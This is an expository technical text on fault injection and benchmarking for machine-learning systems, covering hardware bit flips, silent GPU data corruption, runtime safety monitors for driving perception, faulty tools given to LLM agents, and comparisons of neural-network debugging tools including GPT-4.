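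On nine classifiers that were new to the predictor, TensorMutation's mutants had a median overlap of 0.232 with the DeepCrime mutants they were supposed to copy. As a control, Ahmed and colleagues changed the weights by the same amount in random directions. This gave a median overlap of 0.126, but TensorMutation's overlap was higher on only five of the nine classifiers. The predicted weight changes had a median error of 1.03, slightly worse than the 1 that predicting no change would give, though their direction was better than chance.

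The more important test used 12 real bugs.

| Source of the mutants | Median overlap with the real bug |
|---|---|
| TensorMutation | 0.181 |
| DeepCrime | 0.130 |
| Random changes of the same size as TensorMutation's | 0.117 |
| DeepMutation++ | 0.058 |

TensorMutation's lead over DeepMutation++, the existing post-training tool, is statistically significant, but its leads over DeepCrime and the random changes are not. Its realism may be similar to DeepCrime's, but a moderate difference in either direction could easily go unnoticed with only 12 bugs. Two of those bugs gave an overlap of zero for every method because their test sets were almost useless.

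The random changes came almost as close to the real bugs as DeepCrime's mutants did, probably because every classifier has some borderline inputs that it gets wrong after almost any disturbance. These inputs would give a mutant and a bug some overlap even if they had nothing else in common. The larger study of 86 bugs had no random control, so part of its overlap of 0.15 to 0.25 may also come from borderline inputs.

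TensorMutation is also not yet ready for safety-critical models. Ahmed and colleagues tested it only on multilayer perceptrons, the simplest kind of neural network, and left out all operators that damage training data. They also excluded three programs whose networks had between 6.9 and 12.7 million connections, because the predictor would have needed too much memory and time. SMIRK's pedestrian detector, which is small by current standards, has about 7.5 million parameters and a more complicated structure.

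## Faults injected into running systems: hardware, sensors and tools

A mutant imitates a mistake made while building a model. Other faults arise only once the model is in use, such as when a chip miscalculates, fog hides the road, or an outside service stops responding. Experimenters imitate these faults through fault injection, much as in the DBench-OLTP benchmark for databases, and can use the results to estimate the coverage factor.

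### What one flipped bit can do

Computers often store a weight as a 32-bit floating-point number, with 1 sign bit, 8 exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. If s is the sign bit, E the exponent read as a whole number and F the fraction, the value is

(−1)^s × 2^(E − 127) × (1 + F).

The weight 0.5 has s = 0, E = 126 and F = 0. The effect of a flip depends on which bit it hits.

| Bit flipped | New value |
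|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Top exponent bit | about 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| Second exponent bit | about 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Top fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.50000006 |

The top exponent bit is 0 in every weight between −2 and 2, which covers nearly all the weights in a typical network. Flipping it multiplies the weight by 2¹²⁸ or pushes it past the largest number the format can hold, and the error then spreads through the later layers. But only one of a weight's 32 bits has this effect. Most other flips shrink the weight or change it slightly, and the network often gives the same answer as before.

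The effect of a bit flip also depends on the number format. In float16, a 16-bit format with 5 exponent bits, flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.5 into 32,768. Bfloat16 also has 16 bits but uses 8 for the exponent, as the 32-bit format does, so the same flip gives 1.7 × 10³⁸ in both. A random flip is twice as likely to hit that bit in bfloat16 as in the 32-bit format, because each number has half as many bits.

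Tools called injectors automate these experiments. TensorFI gives a TensorFlow program extra operations that can corrupt their own outputs. PyTorchFI attaches small functions to a PyTorch model's layers to alter a weight or a neuron's output while the model runs. The experimenter chooses the layer and the type of error, runs the model on the same input with and without the fault, and compares the outputs. Each run takes about as long as an ordinary prediction, so thousands of injections are practical.

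Random injection finds few dangerous faults in a complete driving system. In 2019 Jha and colleagues tested driving software from Nvidia and Baidu with a tool called DriveFI. Several weeks of random injection produced no fault that endangered the car. They then trained a model to predict how a fault would change the car's movement and whether the car would still have room to stop, and injected the faults that looked dangerous. They found 561 safety-critical faults this way in under four hours. Engineers can use these faults to find weaknesses in the software, but not to estimate a coverage factor, because the search selected them for being dangerous. The random injections are better evidence for that estimate, provided that real faults are equally random.

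### Silent corruption in computing fleets

Field data on hardware faults come mostly from data centres that train large language models. Silent data corruption occurs when a chip produces a wrong result and nothing reports an error. The chips in cars are different and often have extra protection, but few comparable figures for them are public.

ByteDance checked its training jobs for such errors over 35 million GPU-hours. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. Only three of the incidents caused a visible failure. The average was one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours, or about one every eight days for a job on 10,000 GPUs. Google estimated a similar rate for training its Gemini models, one every week or two (cited in *TrainSDC*, 2026). The true rate at ByteDance was probably somewhat higher, because the system checked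 only a sample of some calculations and other methods found one more faulty GPU.

Every incident that Lei and colleagues detected recurred on the same device, so the average of one incident per GPU in about 220 years is misleading. As the company removed faulty GPUs, the count fell from 13 incidents in the first half of the period to 5 in the second. A constant failure rate λ is therefore a poor model of these faults, since most chips seem to have no such defect and a few fail repeatedly.

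Defective chips are hard to recognise because they give correct results most of the time. Lei and colleagues repeated the same small training run 50 times on one defective chip, and only one run went wrong. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs, also from ByteDance. When they replayed the calculation that had raised the alarm, some GPUs failed every time and others as rarely as once in 100 million attempts. Only a quarter of the defects appeared in tests before deployment, and 40% appeared after about a year of use. Standard stress tests missed more than 60% of the defective devices, because many faults occur only with a particular operation and a particular range of numbers.

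Zheng and colleagues also ran matrix multiplications in six number formats on four of the GPUs. All four gave correct results in both 16-bit formats, and each failed in the ordinary 32-bit format, the 64-bit format or both. They suggest that high-precision circuits are larger and so have more places for a defect. However, the ordinary 32-bit and 64-bit formats used different circuits from the other four, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of format from that of circuit.

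The two teams disagree about memory as a source of silent corruption. Zheng and colleagues rule it out in their cases because error-correcting codes protect it. Lei and colleagues traced one incident to a single-bit flip in memory that the codes did not detect, but this explained only one of the eight faulty machines they analysed in detail.

Corruption during training can also persist in the finished model. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained models on faulty machines that Amazon had withdrawn from service and compared them with models trained on healthy machines. Most corruptions disturbed the calculations only slightly, but the models could still finish with different weights. *TrainSDC* adds that the largest immediate error is not always the most harmful, because some errors fade as training continues while others skew later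 updates.

### What a realistic hardware faultload looks like

Most injectors flip one random bit, or two neighbouring bits. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, tested that convention on a detailed simulation of an Nvidia data-centre GPU. They held one wire at a time permanently at 0 or 1, as a manufacturing defect or wear might, and ran 63 small programs that add and multiply numbers. Over more than three million hours of simulator time, about 25,000 runs ended in silent corruption and produced some 600 million wrong values in total.

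| Wrong value | Share |
|---|---|
| Zero in place of the right number | 50.7% |
| Another valid number | 48.3% |
| Infinity or "not a number" | 1.0% |

Fewer than 40% of the wrong but valid numbers differed from the right one by a single bit. In earlier field data for ordinary processors, that share was 72% to 98%. The exponent bits were the least likely to change, so a flip from 0.5 to 10³⁸ is rarer than uniform random injection would suggest. The errors also came in groups. A fault in the scheduling circuits often corrupted between 20% and 75% of the output of one of the GPU's processors.

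A standard injector therefore overstates the chance of a single enormous value and omits the loss of a whole block of results. Tung and colleagues offer their measured distributions as a template for better injectors, but the template suits permanent defects in one type of chip. A single flipped bit may still be a fair imitation of the brief faults that cosmic rays cause. Also, none of the 63 programs was a complete neural network.

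### Range checks, duplication and checksums

The protection that needs the least computing is a range check. Engineers run the model on its training data, record the smallest and largest output of each layer, and later clip anything outside that range. If a neuron's output never exceeded 12 in training and a bit flip raises it to 10³⁸, the check cuts it to 12, and the network can often still produce the right output despite the remaining error. Ranger, a tool that Chen, Li and Pattabiraman published in 2021, works this way. On eight networks, it made wrong outputs from injected faults 3 to 50 times less frequent, with no loss of accuracy and almost no extra computing.

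Those results depend on the faultload. Ranger's developers imitated brief hardware faults with random bit flips, which cause most of their damage through rare, very large values. In Tung and colleagues' simulation of permanent defects, half of the wrong values were zeros. Zero lies within the normal range of most layers, so a range check would probably help much less against these defects. Checking only for infinity and "not a number", as many training programs do, would catch about 1% of the wrong values.

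Duplication can detect an error whatever the wrong value is, provided the two calculations do not share the defect. Running everything twice and comparing the results doubles the computation, and correcting errors by majority vote triples it because a vote needs three runs. Selective duplication repeats only the parts of a network where injected faults most often change the answer. With their tool HarDNN, Mahmoud and colleagues (2020) made SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, about ten times more resilient for 30% more computation. Because the parts are chosen by fault injection, a different faultload might lead to a different selection.

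Matrix multiplication, which takes up most of a large network's computing time, allows a cheaper check. Let 1 stand for a column of ones. For any matrices A and B,

(AB)1 = A(B1).

The left side adds up each row of the product, and the right side gets the same sums without calculating the product. For example, suppose A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), with sums 41 and 93. The row sums of B are 11 and 15, and multiplying A by those also gives 41 and 93. If a fault turns the 22 into 23, the first row adds up to 42 instead of 41, and the check fails. For matrices of size n, the product takes about n³ multiplications and the check about n².

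Rounding complicates this, because in a 16-bit format the two sides differ slightly even on a fault-free chip. ByteDance's system, AEGIS, keeps the sums in 32-bit precision, flags suspicious differences, and recalculates the flagged part when the GPU would otherwise be idle. It also compares results that training already computes twice. In an injection experiment, 16-bit checksums detected errors as reliably as 32-bit checksums only when the errors were about 10,000 times larger. Lei and colleagues measured an overhead of 0.86% in production, where AEGIS checks only a sample of multiplications. The overhead is about 2% when it checks all of them.

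In a later trial, AEGIS identified all eight faulty machines, while the manufacturer's diagnostic tests identified two. The comparison is biased towards AEGIS, because all eight machines had passed the company's offline tests before training and AEGIS may have exposed their faults in the first place. A car would also need a faster response than a training job, which can return to a copy saved before the error. An emergency brake has to recalculate within a fraction of a second or fall back on something simpler.

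### Fog, snow and severity levels

Input faults are easier to imitate, because anyone can blur a photograph. ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019, applies 15 corruptions to a standard set of test images, including noise, blur, snow, fog and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. It is in effect a faultload benchmark for cameras, with fixed faults and a fixed measure. If E(s, c) is a model's error rate under corruption c at severity s, its score for that corruption is

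CE(c) = [E(1, c) + … + E(5, c)] / [R(1, c) + … + R(5, c)],

where R is the error rate of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012. The overall score is the average over the 15 corruptions.

The five severity levels in ImageNet-C are settings in an image-processing program and don't reflect how often such conditions occur. Suppose a detector misses 5%, 8%, 12%, 20% and 35% of pedestrians at the five levels of fog. The plain average is 16%. If 70% of the foggy driving in some region is at level 1, and the other levels account for 20%, 7%, 2% and 1%, the detector misses 6.7% of pedestrians in fog there. To estimate those shares, somebody would have to match each level to a visibility in metres and then consult weather records. The result would still be approximate, because ImageNet-C adds fog without regard to distance, whereas real fog hides a pedestrian at 80 metres far more than one at 10.

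Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, tested the widely used object detector YOLOv4 in CARLA, a driving simulator that can render weather in three dimensions. The detector had to report any pedestrian within 30 metres with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of images. It failed to do so, without any warning, in 31 of 100 difficult scenarios with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. In one of these failures, a low sun blinded the camera for about a second and a half, and the detector lost a pedestrian for 12 consecutive images. The scenarios were designed to expose weaknesses, so the 31% does not estimate how often the detector would fail on the road.

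Yang and Wang also built a runtime monitor that follows each object over time and raises an alarm when the requirement is broken. It caught 29 of the 31 failures and raised no false alarm in 100 ordinary scenarios. The detection rate is high partly because the monitor checks almost the same rule that defines a failure. In the two cases it missed, the detector had confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The absence of false alarms is also limited evidence, because with only 100 scenarios the true rate could still be 3.6% per scenario, which would be intolerable in a car that passes pedestrians all day.

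### Benchmarking runtime monitors

Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, compared monitors on a shared faultload. They adapted FARM, an established scheme for fault-injection experiments that co-author Jean Arlat had helped devise. FARM stands for the four things an experimenter has to specify.

- Faults: altered or unfamiliar images, in five groups. These were new classes of object, noise, severe sensor failures, shifts such as snow or rotation, and adversarial images, which somebody has changed slightly to fool the model.
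- Activations: the normal work during which the faults occur, here a stream of ordinary images from CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs.
- Readouts: the classifier's answer, the true answer, whether the monitor raised an alarm, and the time and memory used.
- Measures: scores calculated from the readouts.

The faults and activations together made 79 test sets. The classifier was LeNet, a small, old network with about 100,000 parameters. Of the three monitors, one reconstructs each image and rejects those it reconstructs badly, another checks for unusual activity inside the classifier, and the third uses the classifier's confidence.

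The main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a monitor that is always right, 0 for one that does no better than chance, and −1 for one that is always wrong. With TP and FP for true and false alarms, and TN and FN for correct and mistaken silence, it is

(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

| Heaviest setting | Reconstruction | Internal activity | Confidence |
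|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, CIFAR-10 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| Fog, CIFAR-10 | 0.47 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Snow, traffic signs | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Fog, traffic signs | −0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Ferreira and colleagues concluded that the monitors were no more accurate than random ones, and found no significant difference between them over all 79 sets. The reconstruction monitor was very good at recognising snow on traffic signs but worse than chance at recognising fog. Testing it only on snow would have given the wrong impression, which is a good argument for a broad faultload.

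The monitors also lowered scores on ordinary images because they rejected correct answers. The classifier scored 0.96 on ordinary traffic signs alone, but between 0.50 and 0.64 with a monitor. Monitoring took about 96% of the processing time. With the reconstruction monitor, each image took 0.23 seconds on a laptop, too slow for SMIRK's rate of ten images a second. Later monitors and larger classifiers may well do better, so these results apply only to the three methods tested.

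A monitor that detects unfamiliar images also won't necessarily detect mistakes. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, illustrate this with a European car that reads road signs. A Chinese sign lies outside the conditions the car was designed for. A rare European sign lies within them but hardly appears in the training data. The model may also have failed to learn a sign that is in the data. A monitor that compares images with the training data is unlikely to catch this last case, because the image looks familiar.

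### Safety gained, hazard left and availability lost

A monitor that stops the car at every image would prevent every collision but make the car useless. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) proposes three measures that show this trade-off. Each test case gets a safety score S and a mission score M, which measures how well the system does its job.

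safety gain = average of (S with the monitor − S without it)

residual hazard = average of (S with a perfect model − S with the monitor)

availability cost = average of (M without the monitor − M with it)

Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the hazard of the system with no monitor.

The measures were applied to a simulated car with an emergency brake. In each of 53 runs, a pedestrian stepped out between parked cars while smoke, sun flare, missing pixels or one of nine other disturbances affected the camera. A monitor stopped the car if the image had too little contrast or a detection appeared too suddenly to be plausible.

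A run scored −1 for safety if the car hit the pedestrian and 0 otherwise. Without the monitor, about 15% of runs, or 8 of the 53, ended in an accident, and the monitor prevented half of these accidents. The safety gain and the residual hazard were therefore both 4/53, or about 0.075. The mission score was the share of the run's 220 images during which the car was moving. The monitor lowered it by 0.80, or about 176 images per run.

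Guerin and colleagues also scored the same monitor image by image, as most research does. It caught about three-quarters of the detector's errors and raised false alarms on 6.5% of images. Scoring this way makes the monitor look much better than it was in use, because 6.5% of 220 images is an average of 14 false alarms per run, and a single alarm stopped the car for good. The simulation somewhat exaggerates the harm from false alarms, because a real car could set off again and the monitor would presumably raise fewer alarms on clear images. The estimate of the benefit is also rough, because it rests on 4 accidents prevented out of 8, and the true share could be anywhere from 16% to 84%.

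False alarms can reduce safety as well as waste time. In another of their experiments, a monitor checked possible emergency landing sites for a drone over a city. It removed about 80% of the hazard when each site was assessed separately, but about a third when the hazard was measured where the drone actually came down. The reduction was smaller because when the monitor rejected every good site, the drone opened its parachute wherever it was.

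### A monitor with a proof

The Simplex architecture pairs a capable but unverifiable component with a simple, verifiable one that takes over when the capable component outputs an unsafe command. This resembles Littlewood and Rushby's pair of channels, one complex and one simple enough to be free of faults. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) applies the Simplex architecture to a car driven by an ML model.

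Their safety layer contains no ML. It finds obstacles from the geometry of laser measurements, and earlier work had proved that it always detects an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. With invented values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.2 metres, it is certain to detect a one-metre obstacle within 80 metres. A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared can stop in that distance from about 110 km/h, ignoring reaction time. Below the safe speed, the layer can always stop the car if the ML model misses an obstacle.

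The drawback is again unnecessary braking, because the layer cannot determine whether an obstacle is in the car's own lane. Bansal and colleagues let the layer use the ML model's estimate of the lane markings, which safety engineers would normally forbid. They prove that this preserves the original guarantee if neither lane detection nor obstacle detection depends on the other's output. They also prove that using anything the ML obstacle detector depends on would break the guarantee.

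The design was tested in CARLA by recording the ML model's actions on an empty road and replaying them with an obstacle present, which imitates a missed detection exactly. Each combination was run ten times.

| System | Obstacle in the car's lane: collisions | Obstacle beside the lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| ML model alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| With the earlier safety layer | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
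| With lane information added | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

With either safety layer, the car never got past an obstacle in its own lane, because each run ended once the car had stopped. In a separate simulator, the layer could pass its obstacle positions to a route planner in time for a lane change, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs.

The guarantee holds only if the sensors work, lane detection is correct, and the obstacle is stationary or moving away. It does not cover a pedestrian who walks into the road, as in Tempe. If lane and obstacle detection both fail, danger is more likely with the new safety layer than with the earlier one. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault alone leads to a dangerous action, f₂ the same probability for a missed obstacle, and f₃ the probability that a lane fault misleads the safety layer. When both detectors fail, the probability of danger is f₁ with the earlier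 layer and f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ with the new one. If f₁, f₂ and f₃ are all 0.5, the probability is 50% with the earlier layer, 62.5% with the new one, and 75% with no safety layer.

Bansal and colleagues treat this double failure as outside the guarantee, but it may not be rare, because one network produced both the lane estimates and the obstacle detections from the same sensors. Heavy fog or a defective chip could corrupt both outputs at once. The replayed faults could not test this case because they left lane detection intact.

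### Broken tools for language-model agents

Agents depend on outside tools much as a car depends on its sensors. Many connect to them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for requests and replies. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) built an injector that sits between agent and tool. It can return an error message, delay or withhold a reply, make slight or serious changes to the reply's content, or give that content the wrong data type.

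Unlike most of the experimenters above, they took the mixture of faults from records. They collected 57,240 discussions from 1,774 open-source tool projects and had a language model classify the failures. Two researchers checked a sample of 117 by hand. Error messages made up 71% of the resulting faultload, wrong content 19%, and late or missing replies 10%. About 91% of the faults were permanent, so once one began, every later matching request failed too.

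The experiment ran every combination of two language models, three agent frameworks, three conditions (no injector, an idle injector and an active one) and 25 tasks three times, for a total of 1,350 runs. The models were OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models with 20 and 120 billion parameters, both much less capable than today's best. Another language model graded the results.

Injecting faults lowered the average score for completing the task from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. Most runs still finished, so the lower scores came mainly from worse answers. The larger model kept no more of its normal score than the smaller one, though the uncertainty is too wide to rule out a modest difference. The drop ranged from 19% for converting units to 97% for looking up live data about games. An agent can convert units from memory, and one run that did so scored 9.8 for fulfilling the request and 1.2 for its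 use of tools.

The LangChain framework tolerated faults best, but the frameworks did not face equal numbers of them. Agents in another framework made more requests and met an average of 8.6 faults per run, compared with 2.3 for LangChain's agents. Iannillo and colleagues therefore call the difference between frameworks suggestive. Injecting the same number of faults into each run would have made tolerance easier to compare, but it would have hidden the fact that agents that make more requests are exposed to more faults.

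They also point out that people rarely report a fault that disappears by itself, so permanent faults are overrepresented in the records. Only 9 of the 1,905 faults in the experiment were brief or intermittent. A retry can overcome those faults, but no agent can fetch live data through a tool that never works again. Much of the fall in scores may therefore reflect tasks that had become impossible, and an agent that reported the broken tool could still have scored badly.

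## Comparisons of debugging tools on shared faults

Jahan, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Detection and Diagnosis of Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, tried their own debugging tool, DEFault, and four existing ones on a program from a Stack Overflow question. The program was a network that classified car crashes in photographs as minor, moderate or severe, and its accuracy was only 32%, no better than guessing. The accepted reply identified three faults: the wrong number of outputs in the last layer, an unsuitable activation function in that layer, and an unsuitable loss function. DEFault was the only one of the five tools to find all three.

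The example was chosen to introduce DEFault, so it is weak evidence that DEFault is better in general. A shared faultload should allow a fairer comparison, because every tool is tested on the same faults and nobody picks them to suit one tool.

### How the tools look for faults

NeuraLint examines a program without running it. It turns the network into a graph of layers and connections and checks the graph against 23 rules. One rule is that a layer's starting weights must not all be equal, because neurons that start out identical learn identically. Other rules require that each layer's output fit the next layer's input and that the loss function suit the last layer.

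DeepLocalize, DeepDiagnosis and UMLAUT monitor values during training. The developer adds a callback, which is code that the framework runs at set points, such as after each epoch. DeepLocalize records the loss, weights, gradients and neuron outputs and compares them with a list of known symptoms, such as a loss that has become "not a number". *DeepDiagnosis* extends this approach by also suggesting repairs, such as a different activation function when the gradients shrink to almost nothing. UMLAUT combines monitoring with checks on the program's structure, using ten rules of thumb that its developers collected from textbooks, courses and blogs.

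DeepFD learns to recognise faults from examples. Its developers took working programs, put up to five faults into each, and trained them while recording much the same values as the monitoring tools record. They summarised each run in 160 numbers and trained three standard classifiers to recognise five kinds of fault: a wrong loss function, activation function, number of epochs, learning rate (the size of the steps in training) or optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights). DeepFD reports every fault that any of the three classifiers recognises. DEFault works in a similar way but covers more kinds of fault.

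A language model needs no special rules. The user gives it the program, describes the task and asks for likely faults, and the model returns a list in English. In the comparison below, the model read the code but did not train the network or receive any output from running it. It relied on patterns from the code and discussion in its training data.

### Thirteen artificial faults and nine real programs

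In December 2024, Humbatova, Kim and colleagues published *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning*, the first outside comparison of NeuraLint, DeepDiagnosis, UMLAUT and DeepFD on a checked set of faults. They left out DeepLocalize because its messages do not identify a specific fault to fix. The faultload had 22 faulty programs. Thirteen were DeepCrime mutants of classifiers for handwritten digits, small colour photographs and news reports. The other nine were real programs from the 58 published with DeepFD.

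The other 49 of those 58 failed one of two checks. The researchers first compared each program, its data, its fault and its fix with the original post or code change. They then ran the remaining programs and dropped any bug that did not show up in the faulty version or whose fix brought no significant improvement. The nine that passed both checks all came from Stack Overflow and contained an average of 2.7 faults each.

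The pool of mutants also included a model that steers a car in a driving simulator, the closest in the pool to a safety-critical system. The researchers excluded this model because DeepDiagnosis could not handle it. When Kim and colleagues extended the comparison to repair in June 2025, they excluded the model again because a single repair experiment on it took more than 48 hours.

The two main measures are recall, the share of known faults that a tool reports, and precision, the share of its reports that match known faults. For example, one real program had the wrong optimiser and the wrong learning rate. DeepFD reported both, but it also reported the loss function and the number of epochs, so its recall was 1 and its precision 0.5. The 2025 extension added OpenAI's GPT-4, and the table gives the averages for all five tools.

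| Tool | Recall, artificial | Recall, real | Recall, all 22 | Precision, all 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| DeepFD | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| NeuraLint | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| UMLAUT | 0.31 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| DeepDiagnosis | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.18 |

The specialised tools did badly. UMLAUT and DeepDiagnosis each found a fault in only one of the nine real programs, the same one for both. DeepFD found at least one fault in four of them, but these programs came from its developers' collection, which had also guided their choice of the five fault types. DeepFD also does not identify which layer has the wrong activation function. Excluding the two programs where this matters lowers its overall recall to 0.21, the same as UMLAUT's.

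Even a recall of 0.31 may reflect little skill. Nine of the 13 artificial faults were of kinds that DeepFD can report, and it named four of them. But it usually named three or four of its five kinds for each program, and picking the same number at random would have got 5.4 of the nine right on average. On the real programs, random guessing would have had an expected recall of just under 0.30, the same as DeepFD's. Neither study included random guessing in its localisation tests.

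### When several fixes work

A developer can often improve a network in more than one way, so a tool judged against a single known fix may get no credit for a different suggestion that would have worked. Humbatova and colleagues therefore searched for other fixes. They made every variant of the faulty program that differed in one setting, trained each ten times, and kept those whose average accuracy was at least as high as before. They then changed the five best variants in the same way, and repeated the process for up to 48 hours per fault. They accepted any variant that did at least as well as the known fix as an alternative answer.

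They found an average of 69 alternatives for the artificial faults and 28 for the real ones, but none for four of the 22 programs. With the alternatives included, DeepFD's recall rose from 0.31 to 0.61 and NeuraLint's from 0.22 to 0.39. UMLAUT reached 0.25 and DeepDiagnosis 0.20. In the 2025 extension, GPT-4's recall rose from 0.84 to 0.91. The tools' ranking stayed the same, although DeepFD's lead over NeuraLint was not statistically significant (p = 0.066).

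The original ground truth was too strict, but adding alternative fixes may have made it too generous. Each tool is scored against the fix that gives it the highest recall, so adding alternatives can't lower its recall and gives a wrong guess more chances to match. For the three digit classifiers, the search accepted between 170 and 291 different fixes, presumably because almost any sensible network can classify handwritten digits. Random guessing would also have scored higher with these alternatives. Accepting them also makes it less clear what counts as finding a fault. Training for more epochs can make up for a learning rate that is too low, which is enough for a developer who wants better accuracy, but it leaves the original mistake in the code.

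### Speed and repeatability

On the 18 programs that every tool could handle, DeepDiagnosis took 6 seconds on average, NeuraLint 9, GPT-4 15, UMLAUT 44 and DeepFD 271. DeepFD is slow because it trains each network 20 times. This matters little for these small networks, but a detector that takes two days to train would need 40 days on one machine. The times exclude human work. Every specialised tool needed some manual preparation, and a researcher had to read all of GPT-4's answers and match them to fault types.

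DeepDiagnosis and UMLAUT each gave the same results in all 20 runs, and NeuraLint's rules are deterministic. GPT-4's answers varied between queries even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make its output as predictable as possible. Its lists of suggestions averaged 6.5 items, and their length typically varied by about one item between repeated queries. In one case it repeated the same suggestions until it reached its output limit, after 191 items.

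UMLAUT was stable but repeatedly gave wrong advice. It recommended changing the last layer's activation function to softmax in 20 of the 22 programs, and in nearly three-quarters of those cases the layer already used softmax. Humbatova and colleagues left this misleading advice out of the scores, so UMLAUT's precision in practice would be lower than the table shows.

### GPT-4 as a repair tool

For repair, Kim and colleagues used 30 faulty programs, 21 artificial and nine real. They compared GPT-4 with AutoTrainer, which continues training a faulty model while trying out a fixed list of remedies, and with three methods that search for better settings. One of these picks settings at random. The other two, HEBO and BOHB, use the results so far to decide what to try next. Each search had 20 times as long as the faulty program took to train. The score for a repair is

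(result after repair − result before) / (result with the known fix − result before),

so 1 means that the repair was as good as the known fix.

| Method | Programs significantly improved | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 28 | 1.00 |
| HEBO | 19 | 0.55 |
| BOHB | 19 | 0.45 |
| Random search | 17 | 0.55 |
| AutoTrainer | 10 | 0.18 |

Random search did about as well as the two more sophisticated searches and better than AutoTrainer, a tool built for this purpose. AutoTrainer was at some disadvantage because it could not handle every program, but it also lowered the accuracy of several that it could handle.

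GPT-4's result is impressive, but it was in effect recommending good standard settings for a familiar task rather than repairing faults. After its repairs, all seven faulty versions of the news classifier had an accuracy of 0.81, and all eight versions of a gaze-direction model had an error of 0.032. Kim and colleagues had written the prompt to work without any knowledge of the faults. When they pointed out the faulty settings in early trials, GPT-4's answers hardly changed. Standard settings are useful to a developer with a familiar task, but they can't help when the fault lies outside those settings. One real program also prepared its data wrongly, and its accuracy stayed at 10% after GPT-4's changes, compared with 99% after the known fix.

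These scores are out of date, since GPT-4 was released in 2023 and today's models are far more capable. Some of the improvement had already appeared in tests on ordinary programs written by beginners. According to *Exploring the Potential and Limitations of Large Language Models* (2025), OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 located faults consistently better than smaller models and traditional techniques, while GPT-4 depended heavily on the wording of the request. Running a 2026 model on the same 22 faults would be easy but not very informative. GPT-4 already had a recall of 0.91, so only precision leaves much room for improvement, and a new faultload would be more useful.

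### Reproducing bugs from a report

Newer tests give language models the harder task of turning a bug report into a script that reproduces the bug. RepGen, described in *Imitation Game* (Shah, Rahman and Khomh, 2025), searches the project for code related to the report, writes a plan and generates a script. It then checks the script for errors and has the language model predict whether running it would produce the reported symptoms. If the model predicts that it wouldn't, RepGen tries again, up to five times for each of up to five selections of code.

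RepGen used a model with only 7 billion parameters on an inexpensive graphics card and took four to five minutes per report. In the test on 106 bugs, it succeeded on 80%. The next best result was 60%, from DeepSeek-R1, a model with 685 billion parameters that was also given a few worked examples. RepGen succeeded on 35 bugs that DeepSeek-R1 missed, while DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 14 that RepGen missed.

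Much of RepGen's lead probably comes from its access to the project's code, which the other models did not have. DeepSeek-R1's success rate rose to 73% when it received the code RepGen had selected, along with RepGen's plan, its rewritten report and some of its checks. Current coding agents can search a project themselves, so they would be a tougher comparison. With the stronger GPT-4.1 in place of its small model, RepGen reproduced 8 of the 21 bugs it had missed. Most of the remaining 13 needed particular hardware, files or software that a script cannot supply.

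The choice of bugs matters at least as much as the choice of model. The 106 bugs were the ones the researchers had reproduced themselves within an hour, so 80% is a success rate on bugs already known to be reproducible. *AgentBug-Smith* (2026) describes a similar tool for bugs in an agent's harness, the ordinary code around its language model. It reproduced at most 63 of 225 such bugs (28%), and the best competing tool reproduced 31. The 80% and 28% rates don't show which tool is better, because they come from different sets of bugs. Rates for reproduction by hand vary just as widely. Shah and colleagues cite *Towards Enhancing the Reproducibility of Deep Learning Bugs* (2024) for their figure of 3%, but the researchers in that study reproduced 148 of the 165 bugs they worked on, so the 3% presumably refers to a much larger starting pool.

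The RepGen study also includes one of the few trials with people. Each of 27 developers received two bugs, and 14 of them also received RepGen's scripts. Those with the scripts reproduced 27 of 28 bugs in an average of 11 minutes, while the others reproduced 19 of 26 in an average of 26 minutes. A script that already reproduces the bug naturally helps with that task, and the trial did not measure whether the scripts helped developers fix the bugs. The released tool has yet to be evaluated on a large scale.

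### The same tools on different faultloads

Jahan and colleagues tested five tools on two faultloads. One contained mutants they made from 60 programs, and the other contained 52 real faulty programs from DeepFD's collection. The table shows how often each tool detected that a program was faulty, and how often it correctly identified the kind of fault.

| Tool | Recognised, mutants | Recognised, real | Named, mutants | Named, real |
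|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEFault | 97% | 94% | 92% | 63% |
| DeepFD | 94% | 90% | 76% | 52% |
| UMLAUT | 96% | 91% | 52% | 27% |
| AutoTrainer | 56% | 23% | 35% | 19% |
| DeepLocalize | 75% | 69% | 21% | 13% |

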